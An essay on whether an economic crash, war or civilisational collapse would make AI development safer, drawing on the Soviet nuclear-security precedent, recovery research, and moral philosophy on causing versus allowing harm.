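In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemist at a research plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the plant counted the losses as normal waste. He hoped to sell the uranium to buy a new stove and refrigerator, and the police caught him by chance when they arrested his neighbours for stealing batteries. The next year a naval officer near Murmansk stole 4.5 kilograms of uranium in reactor fuel from a site that an investigator said was guarded less well than potatoes. The officer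 got in through a gap in a fence and broke a padlock.

The scientists were also a danger. In late 1992 the Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, director of one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, shot himself after months when he could not pay his staff.

Two American senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, had seen the danger early. It was a bad time to ask for money, because the United States had just been through a recession and a larger Soviet aid plan had collapsed for lack of support. But researchers at Harvard had spent the autumn of 1991 studying what might happen to the weapons, so the senators had a detailed case to present. In November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million. The Pentagon's part of the programme later cost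 about that much in a typical year, less than half a percent of the defence budget.

By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. The programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than twenty bombs, from a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from old warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations, earning about $17 billion over twenty years.

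The United States, the European Union and Japan also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go.

The work was slow. By early 2001, more than nine years after the Senate vote, the Americans had installed full or partial security systems for only 192 of 603 tonnes of vulnerable nuclear material, according to Congress's auditors. Up to 2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway part of Georgia, and nobody has found it. Russia ended most of the joint work on securing nuclear material at the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine.

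As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb from stolen Soviet material. It's hard to say how much the programme contributed to this, since most guards and scientists stayed at their posts even when they weren't paid. But several hundred million dollars a year was very little to spend on reducing a risk this large, and the money was available quickly because a few people had prepared before the crisis peaked.

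### Why AI would be harder to secure

Once the Americans had flown the uranium out of Kazakhstan, nobody could steal it from there. But a model can be copied, so a government that bought one from a failing company couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy. It would also be too late to buy up the open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

Chips are more like uranium, because people can count, guard and move them. A government that wanted to limit the use of existing models after a crash could buy surplus AI chips while they were cheap. But so many businesses already own these chips that it could hardly buy enough to stop people running models. At most, it could make very large training runs harder.

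AI researchers would also be less tempted than Soviet weapons scientists to sell secrets to a hostile state, because they can do many kinds of software work, while the Soviet scientists had few other employers. The greater harm would come from safety researchers taking other jobs during the slump and not coming back.

The Soviet Union also collapsed while its main rival was rich and willing to help. After a worldwide slump or a war, perhaps no country would have money to spare. Russia let American teams into some of its nuclear sites because it needed the help and no longer treated the United States as an enemy. China and the United States would be much less likely to let each other's inspectors near their models.

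## Whether AI would be safer the second time, after a collapse

After a collapse, existing AI models would eventually stop running, because their chips would fail and nobody could make new ones. But if the survivors' descendants rebuilt an industrial society, they could one day develop advanced AI again. The collapse would have made AI safer in the long run only if they did develop it and handled it better than people today would have.

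### Would anyone survive?

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, studied whether a catastrophe that left some people alive could still lead to extinction within a generation. In her worst case, the catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, leaving about 800,000 survivors, wrecked most infrastructure and caused a severe nuclear winter. She thought extinction was fairly unlikely even then. She expected it to become more likely than not only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

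One of her reasons is that leftover food and goods could give survivors time to learn how to farm and fish. Without such skills, even well-equipped European explorers often starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But many survivors would already know how to farm, since between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers.

Rodriguez's other main reason is that the survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%. Anything that hit every group at once, such as several years without a harvest, would make extinction more likely than these figures. Rodriguez thinks it is very hard to come up with a disaster that would affect the whole world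 equally.

### Would they industrialise again?

The time to recover depends on how far society collapses. Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides recovery into stages, from foraging to farming and then to industry. In a draft she published in 2022, Rodriguez considered the whole recovery. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows, because it began separately in several parts of the world once the climate settled after the last ice age.

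Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to one. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention. Rodriguez assumed that the right conditions appear after about 10,000 years of farming on average, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimated how much faster people could industrialize again using what earlier generations had left them.

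| What would change the pace | Rodriguez's estimate |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover tools and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast |
| Knowledge from books and ruins | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. It would then take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic assumption about Britain. Most of the speedup comes from the estimate for institutions and values, which Rodriguez called very speculative. Without that estimate, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so it could take twice as long as the first time.

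Rodriguez compared these times with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe out humanity, which she put at no more than about once in 870,000 years. This gave a 97% to 99.99% chance that people would survive long enough to recover. She assumed that they would eventually industrialise if nothing killed them first, so the estimate leaves out the chance that they stagnate permanently. In 2022 she warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong. She had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming difficult for a very long time.

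The philosopher William MacAskill is about as confident, putting the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people. *Update on civilizational collapse research* also predicts complete recovery from most collapses. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her project and nobody has direct experience to go on.

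Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, also thinks recovery is more likely than not, but he is less sure. The world wars and the 1918 flu each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so we can't tell from it whether such progress would continue after a similar loss of life. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose caretaker has hardly ever seen one and can't tell what will happen if it loses 40% of its branches.

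He also found that historians disagree about what made progress possible. David Christian told him that a species able to pass on so much knowledge was bound to learn to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, nobody would ever have developed computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a society could recover its farms and towns without ever developing AI again.

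### The fossil fuel objection

Early industry ran on easily reached coal, much of which people have since burned. *Irrecoverable collapse* describes easily accessible fossil fuels as a one-time endowment, and argues that a collapsed civilisation couldn't restart along its original path.

People can generate electricity from wind, water or sunlight, but the heat from fossil fuels is harder to replace. Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* quotes a 2015 essay by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch. Dartnell points out that it is hard to reach blast-furnace temperatures with concentrated sunlight, so people would have to burn something, though not necessarily a fossil fuel. MacAskill (2022) read the essay as concluding that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

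Rodriguez replies that there is still plenty of coal near the surface. A single open mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain did in 1850. Charcoal could replace some coal, since it burns hotter and people can grow more wood. Growing the wood takes a lot of land, but a world that had lost most of its people would have land to spare.

For a collapse in the next few decades, this reply seems good enough. The objection would be stronger if the collapse came after another century of mining, or if it was the second or third. MacAskill once proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, an idea examined in *Should we buy coal mines?*

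### Facing the same danger twice

MacAskill's main argument about reruns concerns a collapse that comes after humanity has safely developed AI far more capable than itself, a point at which many people assume the worst danger will be over. He imagines a pandemic or nuclear war setting civilisation back by a century or more. If people lose their AI systems and the knowledge of how to make them safe, their descendants will have to solve the alignment problem again. He calls this added danger "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder uphill.

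His model uses three quantities:

- p is the chance of existential catastrophe each time a civilisation goes through the dangerous period.
- q is the chance that a civilisation that gets through is then thrown back to the start.
- E is the chance that existential catastrophe happens eventually, on this attempt or a later one.

Catastrophe can happen on the present attempt, with probability p. Otherwise, civilisation can survive, suffer a setback and find itself facing the same eventual risk E as before. So

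E = p + (1 − p)q × E

which rearranges to

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p is 20% and q is 10%, E is 0.2 / 0.92, or about 21.7%. The possibility of reruns adds less than two percentage points. If q is 50%, E rises to 33%.

The extra risk matters more for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Toby Ord, who also works on existential risk, put the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that forces a rerun, and that the rerun carries a 10% risk. Multiplied together, these add 0.5 percentage points, five times the direct risk.

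MacAskill argues that a world with safe and very capable AI could still collapse, because several rival states could control such systems and good defences against engineered diseases could take decades to build. But AI systems and robots don't catch diseases or need food, so they might keep industry going through a pandemic. They would be less help after a war that destroyed the power grid.

MacAskill also accepts that the formula can overstate the risk. It treats each attempt as independent, but much of the uncertainty about AI is about how hard alignment is, and that won't change between attempts. A civilisation that has already survived advanced AI has some evidence that alignment is fairly easy, and therefore that its descendants would survive it too.

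### How knowledge of alignment could disappear

Researchers keep nearly all their alignment work in digital form. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away, so they may start losing data after a few years without power. Hard disks hold data longer, but their moving parts wear out. A society that took a century to restore its power grid would find few working computers, and it would need compatible software as well as hardware to run an old model. MacAskill therefore thinks there is very little chance that people could simply switch an old, trusted AI back on.

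Much of the most useful knowledge, such as which training methods fail in practice and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour, has never been written down, and only a few people have it. A disaster that killed 90% to 99% of people would probably kill most of these experts too, and those who survived would need to spend their time finding food.

People can lose a skill even when examples of the work survive. Builders mostly stopped making concrete structures after the fall of Rome and didn't fully return to them until the 19th century, though the Pantheon was still standing. Modern societies have far more books than Rome did, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Those libraries would preserve a lot of chemistry and medicine, but few of them hold research on AI alignment.

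MacAskill suggests printing the most important findings from alignment research on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and storing copies in several places. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked its chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, to look into microfilming the record of civilisation and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf worked out a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it because news of it might have caused a panic and because they expected the libraries of many university towns to survive a nuclear war anyway. An archive of alignment research could be far smaller and cheaper than theirs.

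Knowledge that survived a collapse might still be useless to the people who found it. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study that models how civilisations collapse and recover, recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge to speed up rebuilding. It also warns that later societies might not know the kits existed, or might take a long time to understand them.

Whether AI would be safer the second time depends partly on which knowledge survives. The basic recipe for capable AI is to train a large neural network on a lot of data, and the most important details might fit in a short book. If the recipe survived but practical knowledge of alignment didn't, the next developers would know more about building dangerous AI than about controlling it. An archive that helped people rebuild industry but contained nothing about alignment could make this worse. But much alignment work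 requires understanding how capable systems work, so an archive that left out the recipe would be of limited use to safety researchers.

### A collapse before advanced AI

MacAskill's formula doesn't show whether a collapse in the near future would make AI safer, because it includes only setbacks that come after a society has survived advanced AI. An earlier collapse needs a different calculation. The one below isn't MacAskill's, and its inputs are guesses.

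Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe if there is no collapse, c the chance that humanity never recovers from one, and p₂ the risk in the rerun. If there is a collapse, humanity can fail by never recovering or by recovering and then failing in the rerun. The collapse therefore lowers long-run risk only if

c + (1 − c)p₂ < p

If p is 20% and c is 5%, p₂ has to be below 0.15 / 0.95, or about 15.8%. The table gives the rerun risk at which a collapse would break even for several other values of p and c.

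| Risk without a collapse (p) | 1% chance of no recovery | 5% chance of no recovery | 10% chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

Someone who thinks AI will probably go well has little to gain from a second attempt and a lot to lose from a failed recovery. But if they think catastrophe is as likely as not, they need to believe only that the second attempt would be slightly safer to conclude that a collapse would improve humanity's long-run prospects. This comparison considers only those prospects and leaves out the deaths, which could run into the billions.

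The rerun risk also has to include the early dangers of nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner pointed out, people would have to face again. If those dangers carried a 3% risk of existential catastrophe, the risk from AI and everything after it would have to be below about 13%, not 15.8%.

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has a different effect here than in MacAskill's case, because if a collapse comes before advanced AI, nobody will have learned whether alignment is easy. If the danger depends mostly on the technology and hardly on who builds it, p₂ will be close to p, and any real chance of never recovering makes the collapse harmful on balance. A collapse can make AI safer only to the extent that different people, with different institutions and more or less time, would get a better result.

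### What could make the rerun safer or more dangerous

The most hopeful possibility is that survivors would remember that the old civilisation had built AI, and historians would be fascinated by how that civilisation ended. Governments that knew this history might regulate AI decades before anyone could build it again.

But people tend to learn about the particular danger that hurt them. Beckstead notes that people still cite the 1918 flu when arguing for pandemic preparedness, but it did much less to make people worry about nuclear weapons. Similarly, survivors of a nuclear war over territory would mostly learn to fear nuclear war. They would learn to fear AI if it had helped to cause the war, for example because one state attacked to stop its rival from developing superintelligence first. The memory would also have to last. If recovery took a thousand years, AI might seem about as relevant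 as a medieval plague does now.

Even strong fear of AI might not spread to every group of survivors. Rodriguez doubts that distrust of technology could hold back recovery for long, because any group that didn't share it would gain an advantage. The least cautious society might then be the first to develop AI.

Slower growth might also help. With less easily mined coal and fewer people, computing power might increase more slowly, which on Yudkowsky's argument would give theorists more time to finish their work before anyone could build dangerous AI. But the second developers might move faster than the first, who spent decades unsure whether neural networks would ever be much use. People who already knew that neural networks worked would invest in them as soon as they had suitable computers, so the last and most dangerous stage could be shorter.

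Most of the extra time would come too early to help. Beckstead thinks it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives, because nobody yet knows what work will be needed. Several centuries spent rebuilding farms and railways would teach people very little about aligning AI. He thinks the quality of the people and institutions in charge when the technology arrives affects the outcome more reliably, and he expects AI is much more likely to be misaligned if an authoritarian state develops it in a violent world.

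MacAskill also expects the rerun to be more dangerous. He thinks today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well by historical standards (which he calls a low bar), so a society picked more or less at random would probably do worse. In one of his illustrations, the risk from AI is 5% now and 20% in a rerun, so a collapse before advanced AI would quadruple the risk even if recovery were certain. Someone who thinks present-day companies and governments are handling AI unusually badly could use the same argument to conclude that a rerun would be safer.

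### Would democracy and good values return?

Much therefore depends on what kind of society would develop AI the second time. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* distinguishes recovering technology from recovering values and political systems, since a society could do one without the other. Beckstead and MacAskill both fear that technology would recover but good values would not. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to improve the long-term future. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, reviews their arguments and finds most of them weak.

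MacAskill argues that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies. Beckstead worries that it could weaken open societies compared with authoritarian ones, especially if it hit the most important regions hardest. OscarD replies that a nuclear war would devastate China and Russia as well as the United States and Europe. The places most likely to survive a nuclear winter include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic.

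OscarD's reply works well for nuclear winter, though it relies partly on answers from AI chatbots. A pandemic could follow a completely different pattern and might favour governments that could close their borders and enforce quarantine. A country that is democratic today might also stop being democratic while rationing food and turning away refugees.

MacAskill also argues that the world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again, so a new civilisation would probably be less democratic. OscarD partly agrees, but thinks that whether the first communities to industrialise are democratic matters more than how many surviving communities are. Research on economic growth suggests that countries with inclusive political institutions do better in the long run, so the first to industrialise might well be democratic. If recovery took only decades or a few centuries, people in places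 like Australia would also remember democracy and might want it back.

The link between democracy and industry is weaker than this suggests. Britain industrialised when only a small minority of its people could vote, and the Soviet Union industrialised under a dictatorship. Memories of democracy would help most if the recovery were short, but Rodriguez's estimates of the recovery time reach thousands of years.

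OscarD had an AI model list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was, to see how often democracy arises independently. It seemed to have done so about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence, but takes it to mean that if a few dozen separate societies survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic features. This is far from showing that the society that developed AI would be democratic.

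The last of these arguments is about values more generally. MacAskill expects the culture after a catastrophe to be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial, and less morally open-minded". OscarD points out that people in every age have thought their own values unusually good because they grew up with them, but still believes moral progress has been real. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but cooperative communities would probably outlast them over several years. OscarD expects values to end up about as good as today's, with some loss but not a complete return to the historical average, because beliefs such as the wrongness of slavery would partly survive.

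This has some historical support. Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience* reports that societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. But people can cooperate within their community and still be hostile to outsiders, and whether the second attempt at AI turned into a race would depend on relations between rival societies.

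OscarD mainly concludes that nobody should be confident either way. That is a fair criticism of Beckstead and MacAskill, but it gives little reason to hope that a collapse would make AI safer. If values and institutions after a collapse are equally likely to be better or worse, they don't make developing AI a second time less risky on average than developing it now, and the chance of never recovering still counts against a collapse.

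Even if good values eventually returned after a collapse, that may not be enough. In a comment on OscarD's post, David Denkenberger wrote that a weakened world might be more vulnerable to a global dictatorship that became permanent. He added that even a temporary decline in values could do lasting harm if advanced AI were developed during it, because the developers might build their values into the AI.

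## The ethics of weighing a catastrophe against AI risk

The break-even calculations for a collapse compared humanity's long-run prospects and left out the people the collapse would kill. Whether a lower risk from AI could ever make up for those deaths is a moral question, and the answer depends partly on what a person does about the disaster. They could cause it, fail to prevent it, welcome it if it happens anyway, prepare to use it, or work to prevent it. Someone can expect a recession to make AI safer without wanting one or trying to start one.

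Consequentialists judge actions only by their results. Other philosophers think people have rights that limit what we may do to them, even to achieve a better result. The table shows roughly what each group would conclude.

| | Consequentialists | People who think rights limit what we may do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a disruption | Right if it has the best expected results | Wrong, except perhaps if nothing else would avert a far greater catastrophe |
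| Failing to prevent one | As bad as causing it, if the results are the same | Easier to justify, but wrong for people with a duty to protect others |
| Welcoming one | Matters only if it affects what people do | Violates nobody's rights, but may reflect badly on the person |
| Preparing to use one | Right if it leads to better use of the time | Permissible within the usual limits |
| Working to prevent one | Right unless the disruption would do more good than harm | Permissible, and often a duty for governments |

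### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts a well-known challenge to this view from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin too, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

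Warren Quinn replied that we need much stronger reasons to justify killing someone than to justify letting someone die, even though an unjustified case of either can be equally bad. On Quinn's view, a government that started a war to slow AI would need a far better justification than one that failed to stop a war between two other countries.

Some cases are harder to classify as causing or allowing harm. Suppose a government has guaranteed its banks' debts, and withdraws the guarantee during a panic in the hope that a crash will slow AI. It didn't start the panic, but it removed a protection people had. Jeff McMahan argues that the classification depends on who provided the protection and whether it was already working without further help. If a firefighter puts up a net to catch a falling person and that person's enemy pulls it away, the enemy has killed them, but somebody who cancels their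 own donation before it reaches a poor village has only allowed harm.

By McMahan's test, the government might count as only allowing the harm, since the guarantee was its own and depended on its continued support. But this wouldn't excuse the government, because governments, like parents, have special duties to the people who depend on them. A parent who lets a child starve isn't excused by having only allowed the harm.

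### Harm as a means and as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect draws another distinction, based on what people intend. It holds that causing serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good can be permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The standard example compares a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will.

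A state that bombed its rival's chip factories might argue that it was targeting the machines and that the workers' deaths were a side effect. It would have a harder time defending a recession it had deliberately caused this way, because a recession slows AI by making people and companies poorer.

But calling the deaths a side effect isn't enough to justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* says that the good must also be large enough to compensate for the harm, and that people who could achieve the same good without the harm should do so. Some Catholic writers also consider how certain the harm is. A deliberate disruption does badly on all three criteria, since people would certainly suffer, the benefit might never come, and there are less harmful ways to slow AI.

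People who believe in such limits disagree about whether the limits are absolute. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts the traditional Catholic ban on ever intentionally killing an innocent person with the view that such limits can give way, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. Human extinction would surely count as a catastrophe, so people with the more flexible view can't reject the argument for disruption on principle. They can still reject it because nobody knows that a disruption would prevent extinction, or that it would be the only way to do so.

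### Welcoming, preparing and preventing

Feeling relieved that an economic slump has slowed AI doesn't make anyone poorer. In *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, the philosopher Neil Delaney distinguishes judging a person's character from judging their actions. Welcoming a disaster is mainly a matter of character. Someone can be glad of the delay and still grieve for the people who lost their homes. We would think much worse of someone who felt only relief when reading about a famine.

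Saying so in public is different because it has consequences. If AI safety researchers cheered a crash, people who had lost their jobs would have good reason to distrust them, and the researchers would find it harder to persuade anyone to use the delay well.

Preparing to use a disruption is much easier to defend. The Harvard researchers who studied what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons didn't cause the Soviet collapse, and their work helped limit the danger from it. Safety groups that keep a cash reserve or draft laws in advance do something similar. Preparation becomes objectionable if people plan to use an emergency to impose rules that voters would otherwise reject, or if it gives them a reason to let the disaster happen.

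There is also a strong case for preventing disasters that doesn't depend on views about the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use published risk estimates to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention, even if future generations don't matter. They also suggest building refuges to help civilisation recover, if people are willing to pay for them.

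A person has a reason not to prevent a particular disaster only if they think it would do more good than harm. The best argument for that view starts from how much worse extinction would be than any other disaster.

### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater". He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so its history so far is a tiny fraction of what is possible.

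Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn all the happiness that future people would have had. Others care less about the total amount of happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these may still be to come.

A consequentialist can apply Parfit's comparison to AI, though Parfit wasn't proposing war as a remedy for anything. Humanity could rebuild after a terrible war that left survivors, but not after extinction. If AI might kill everyone, a disaster that killed many people but made extinction less likely could be the lesser evil.

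If eight billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for 80 years, there will be about 10¹⁷ future lives. Raising the chance of that future by one in a million would then be worth 100 billion lives on average, more than twelve times the number of people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley say this kind of argument "overshoots". It implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which most voters would never accept. A defender can reply that voters often neglect people who have no vote. A more serious problem is that the numbers are just as large if a disruption makes extinction more likely.

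Suppose someone thinks there is a 55% chance that a disaster would lower extinction risk by two percentage points and a 45% chance that it would raise it by two. On average the risk would fall by 0.2 points, which by this arithmetic would justify almost any number of deaths. If their confidence dropped to 49%, the same arithmetic would require them to sacrifice almost anything to prevent the disaster. Nobody can estimate the effects of a war or a depression on AI that precisely. Many consequentialists therefore favour firm rules against killing, since people who break them for the greater good are so often wrong about the results.

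Ordinary people's judgements about extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that only about a quarter of Americans surveyed agreed with Parfit when given a version of his comparison. About half agreed when reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when told that survivors would go on to build a much better world.

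### The sum for people now alive

Some philosophers don't think the absence of future people is a loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that, other things being equal, the world is exactly as good if she doesn't have a third child as if she does. On a view like this, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to the people who die.

We can then ask whether a disaster would improve the survival chances of people alive today. Let f be the share of people it kills, p the risk that AI later kills everyone if there is no disaster, and p₂ that risk after the disaster. Somebody chosen at random survives both with probability (1 − f)(1 − p₂), compared with 1 − p if there is no disaster. The disaster improves their chances only if

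p₂ < (p − f) / (1 − f)

This calculation has the same form as the break-even calculation for a collapse, with deaths in place of the chance of never recovering. If the disaster kills 10% of people and the risk from AI starts at 20%, that risk has to fall below about 11.1% to make up for those deaths. If the disaster kills 20% or more, even completely safe AI couldn't make up for them.

A disaster that killed 0.1% of people, or about eight million, would only have to lower the risk from 20% to about 19.9%. It is therefore easier to imagine a severe recession passing this test than a nuclear war. But a recession might not slow AI much, so it might fail too.

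The sum also favours the disaster in two ways. It counts a death this year the same as a death in 15 years, although the person who dies this year loses more years of life. It also leaves out everything the survivors would suffer, including hunger, injury and the loss of their families.

### Counting future generations

Future people can be added to the sum. Let F be the expected value of all later generations if humanity survives AI, measured in multiples of the value of the lives of people alive today. If the population eventually recovers from the disaster, the condition becomes

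p₂ < 1 − (1 − p)(1 + F) / (1 + F − f)

When F is zero, this gives the same answer as before. As F grows, the deaths in the disaster make less difference to the answer, so it depends heavily on F.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who are very worried about extinction should expect a short future. If humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r times the value of one century. That is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1%.

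The table applies Thorstad's figures to a disaster that kills 10% of people when the risk from AI is 20%. It treats the lives of people alive today as worth about one century.

| Who counts | F | AI risk has to fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0 | 11.1% |
| Future people, with 20% risk in every later century | 4 | 18.4% |
| Future people, with 0.1% risk in every later century | 999 | 19.99% |

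Counting future people makes the disaster much easier to justify. But if Thorstad is right about persistent risk, the disaster would still have to cut the risk from AI by about 1.6 percentage points to be justified, about 200 times the cut required if later centuries were very safe.

The best reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be in a brief "time of perils". He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but will have a long and happy life if they survive it, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. It makes sense for the first person to do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same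 cut is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague, and he doesn't think settling other planets would protect people from misaligned AI. But he doesn't consider whether advanced AI would end the time of perils, because he thinks that possibility raises too many questions for one paper. Many of the people who most fear AI also expect safe AI to protect humanity from other threats, so Thorstad's argument gives them little reason to expect a short future.

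### People who would die waiting

A delay is also bad for people who hope AI will save their lives. Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That limit depends on the very long lifespan, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence only increased the remaining 40 years to 60.

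Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while AI becomes safer. The best delay in years, for people now alive, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch now.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.
- m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1 in 40.
- m₁ is the death rate afterwards, which he sets at 1 in 1,400.

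If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, and about nine years when it is 50%. The best delay is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now.

These assumptions make a long disruption look very bad for people alive today. At a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 22% of them would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year delay. If the initial risk from AI was 20%, even eliminating it wouldn't make up for the delay. If it was 50%, a disaster that killed 10% of people and delayed AI by ten years would have to reduce the risk to about 29%, instead of the 44% from the simpler calculation.

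Old, sick and poor people have the strongest reason to want AI soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral views do, makes the best delay shorter.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But the paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper that he wouldn't endorse a view that considers only existing people as his overall view, though it might be part of a more plausible one. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations would wait longer than the paper's models suggest.

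### When survival is not clearly good

People with suffering-focused views think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and some of them aren't sure that human survival is good. A civilisation that spread through space might multiply suffering, for example by creating vast numbers of digital minds that could suffer. This worry is the reason for Brian Tomasik's doubts about preventing catastrophes.

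Even so, his view doesn't clearly favour disruption, because the survivors might build a crueller society with the same technology. Lowering extinction risk from AI might not reduce suffering either, since nobody knows whether people or the AI systems that replaced them would cause more of it.

Critics object that if reducing suffering is all that matters, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly. Simon Knutsson replies in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that killing everyone would be right if happier beings took their place. Someone who holds either view can avoid this conclusion by also accepting a rule against killing. Writers on suffering-focused ethics generally reject violence and recommend cooperating with people who have other values.

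### Who pays and who decides

Many of the people harmed by a disruption would have no part in building AI. In 2009, the World Bank economists Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady projected that the global financial crisis, which began with American mortgages, would cause 30,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in a single year. A crash in AI shares could have similar effects.

Poor people would also benefit if a disruption prevented extinction, and nobody asked them before exposing them to the risk from AI. This strengthens their complaint against the companies and governments creating the danger, but it doesn't give anyone permission to remove it by harming them.

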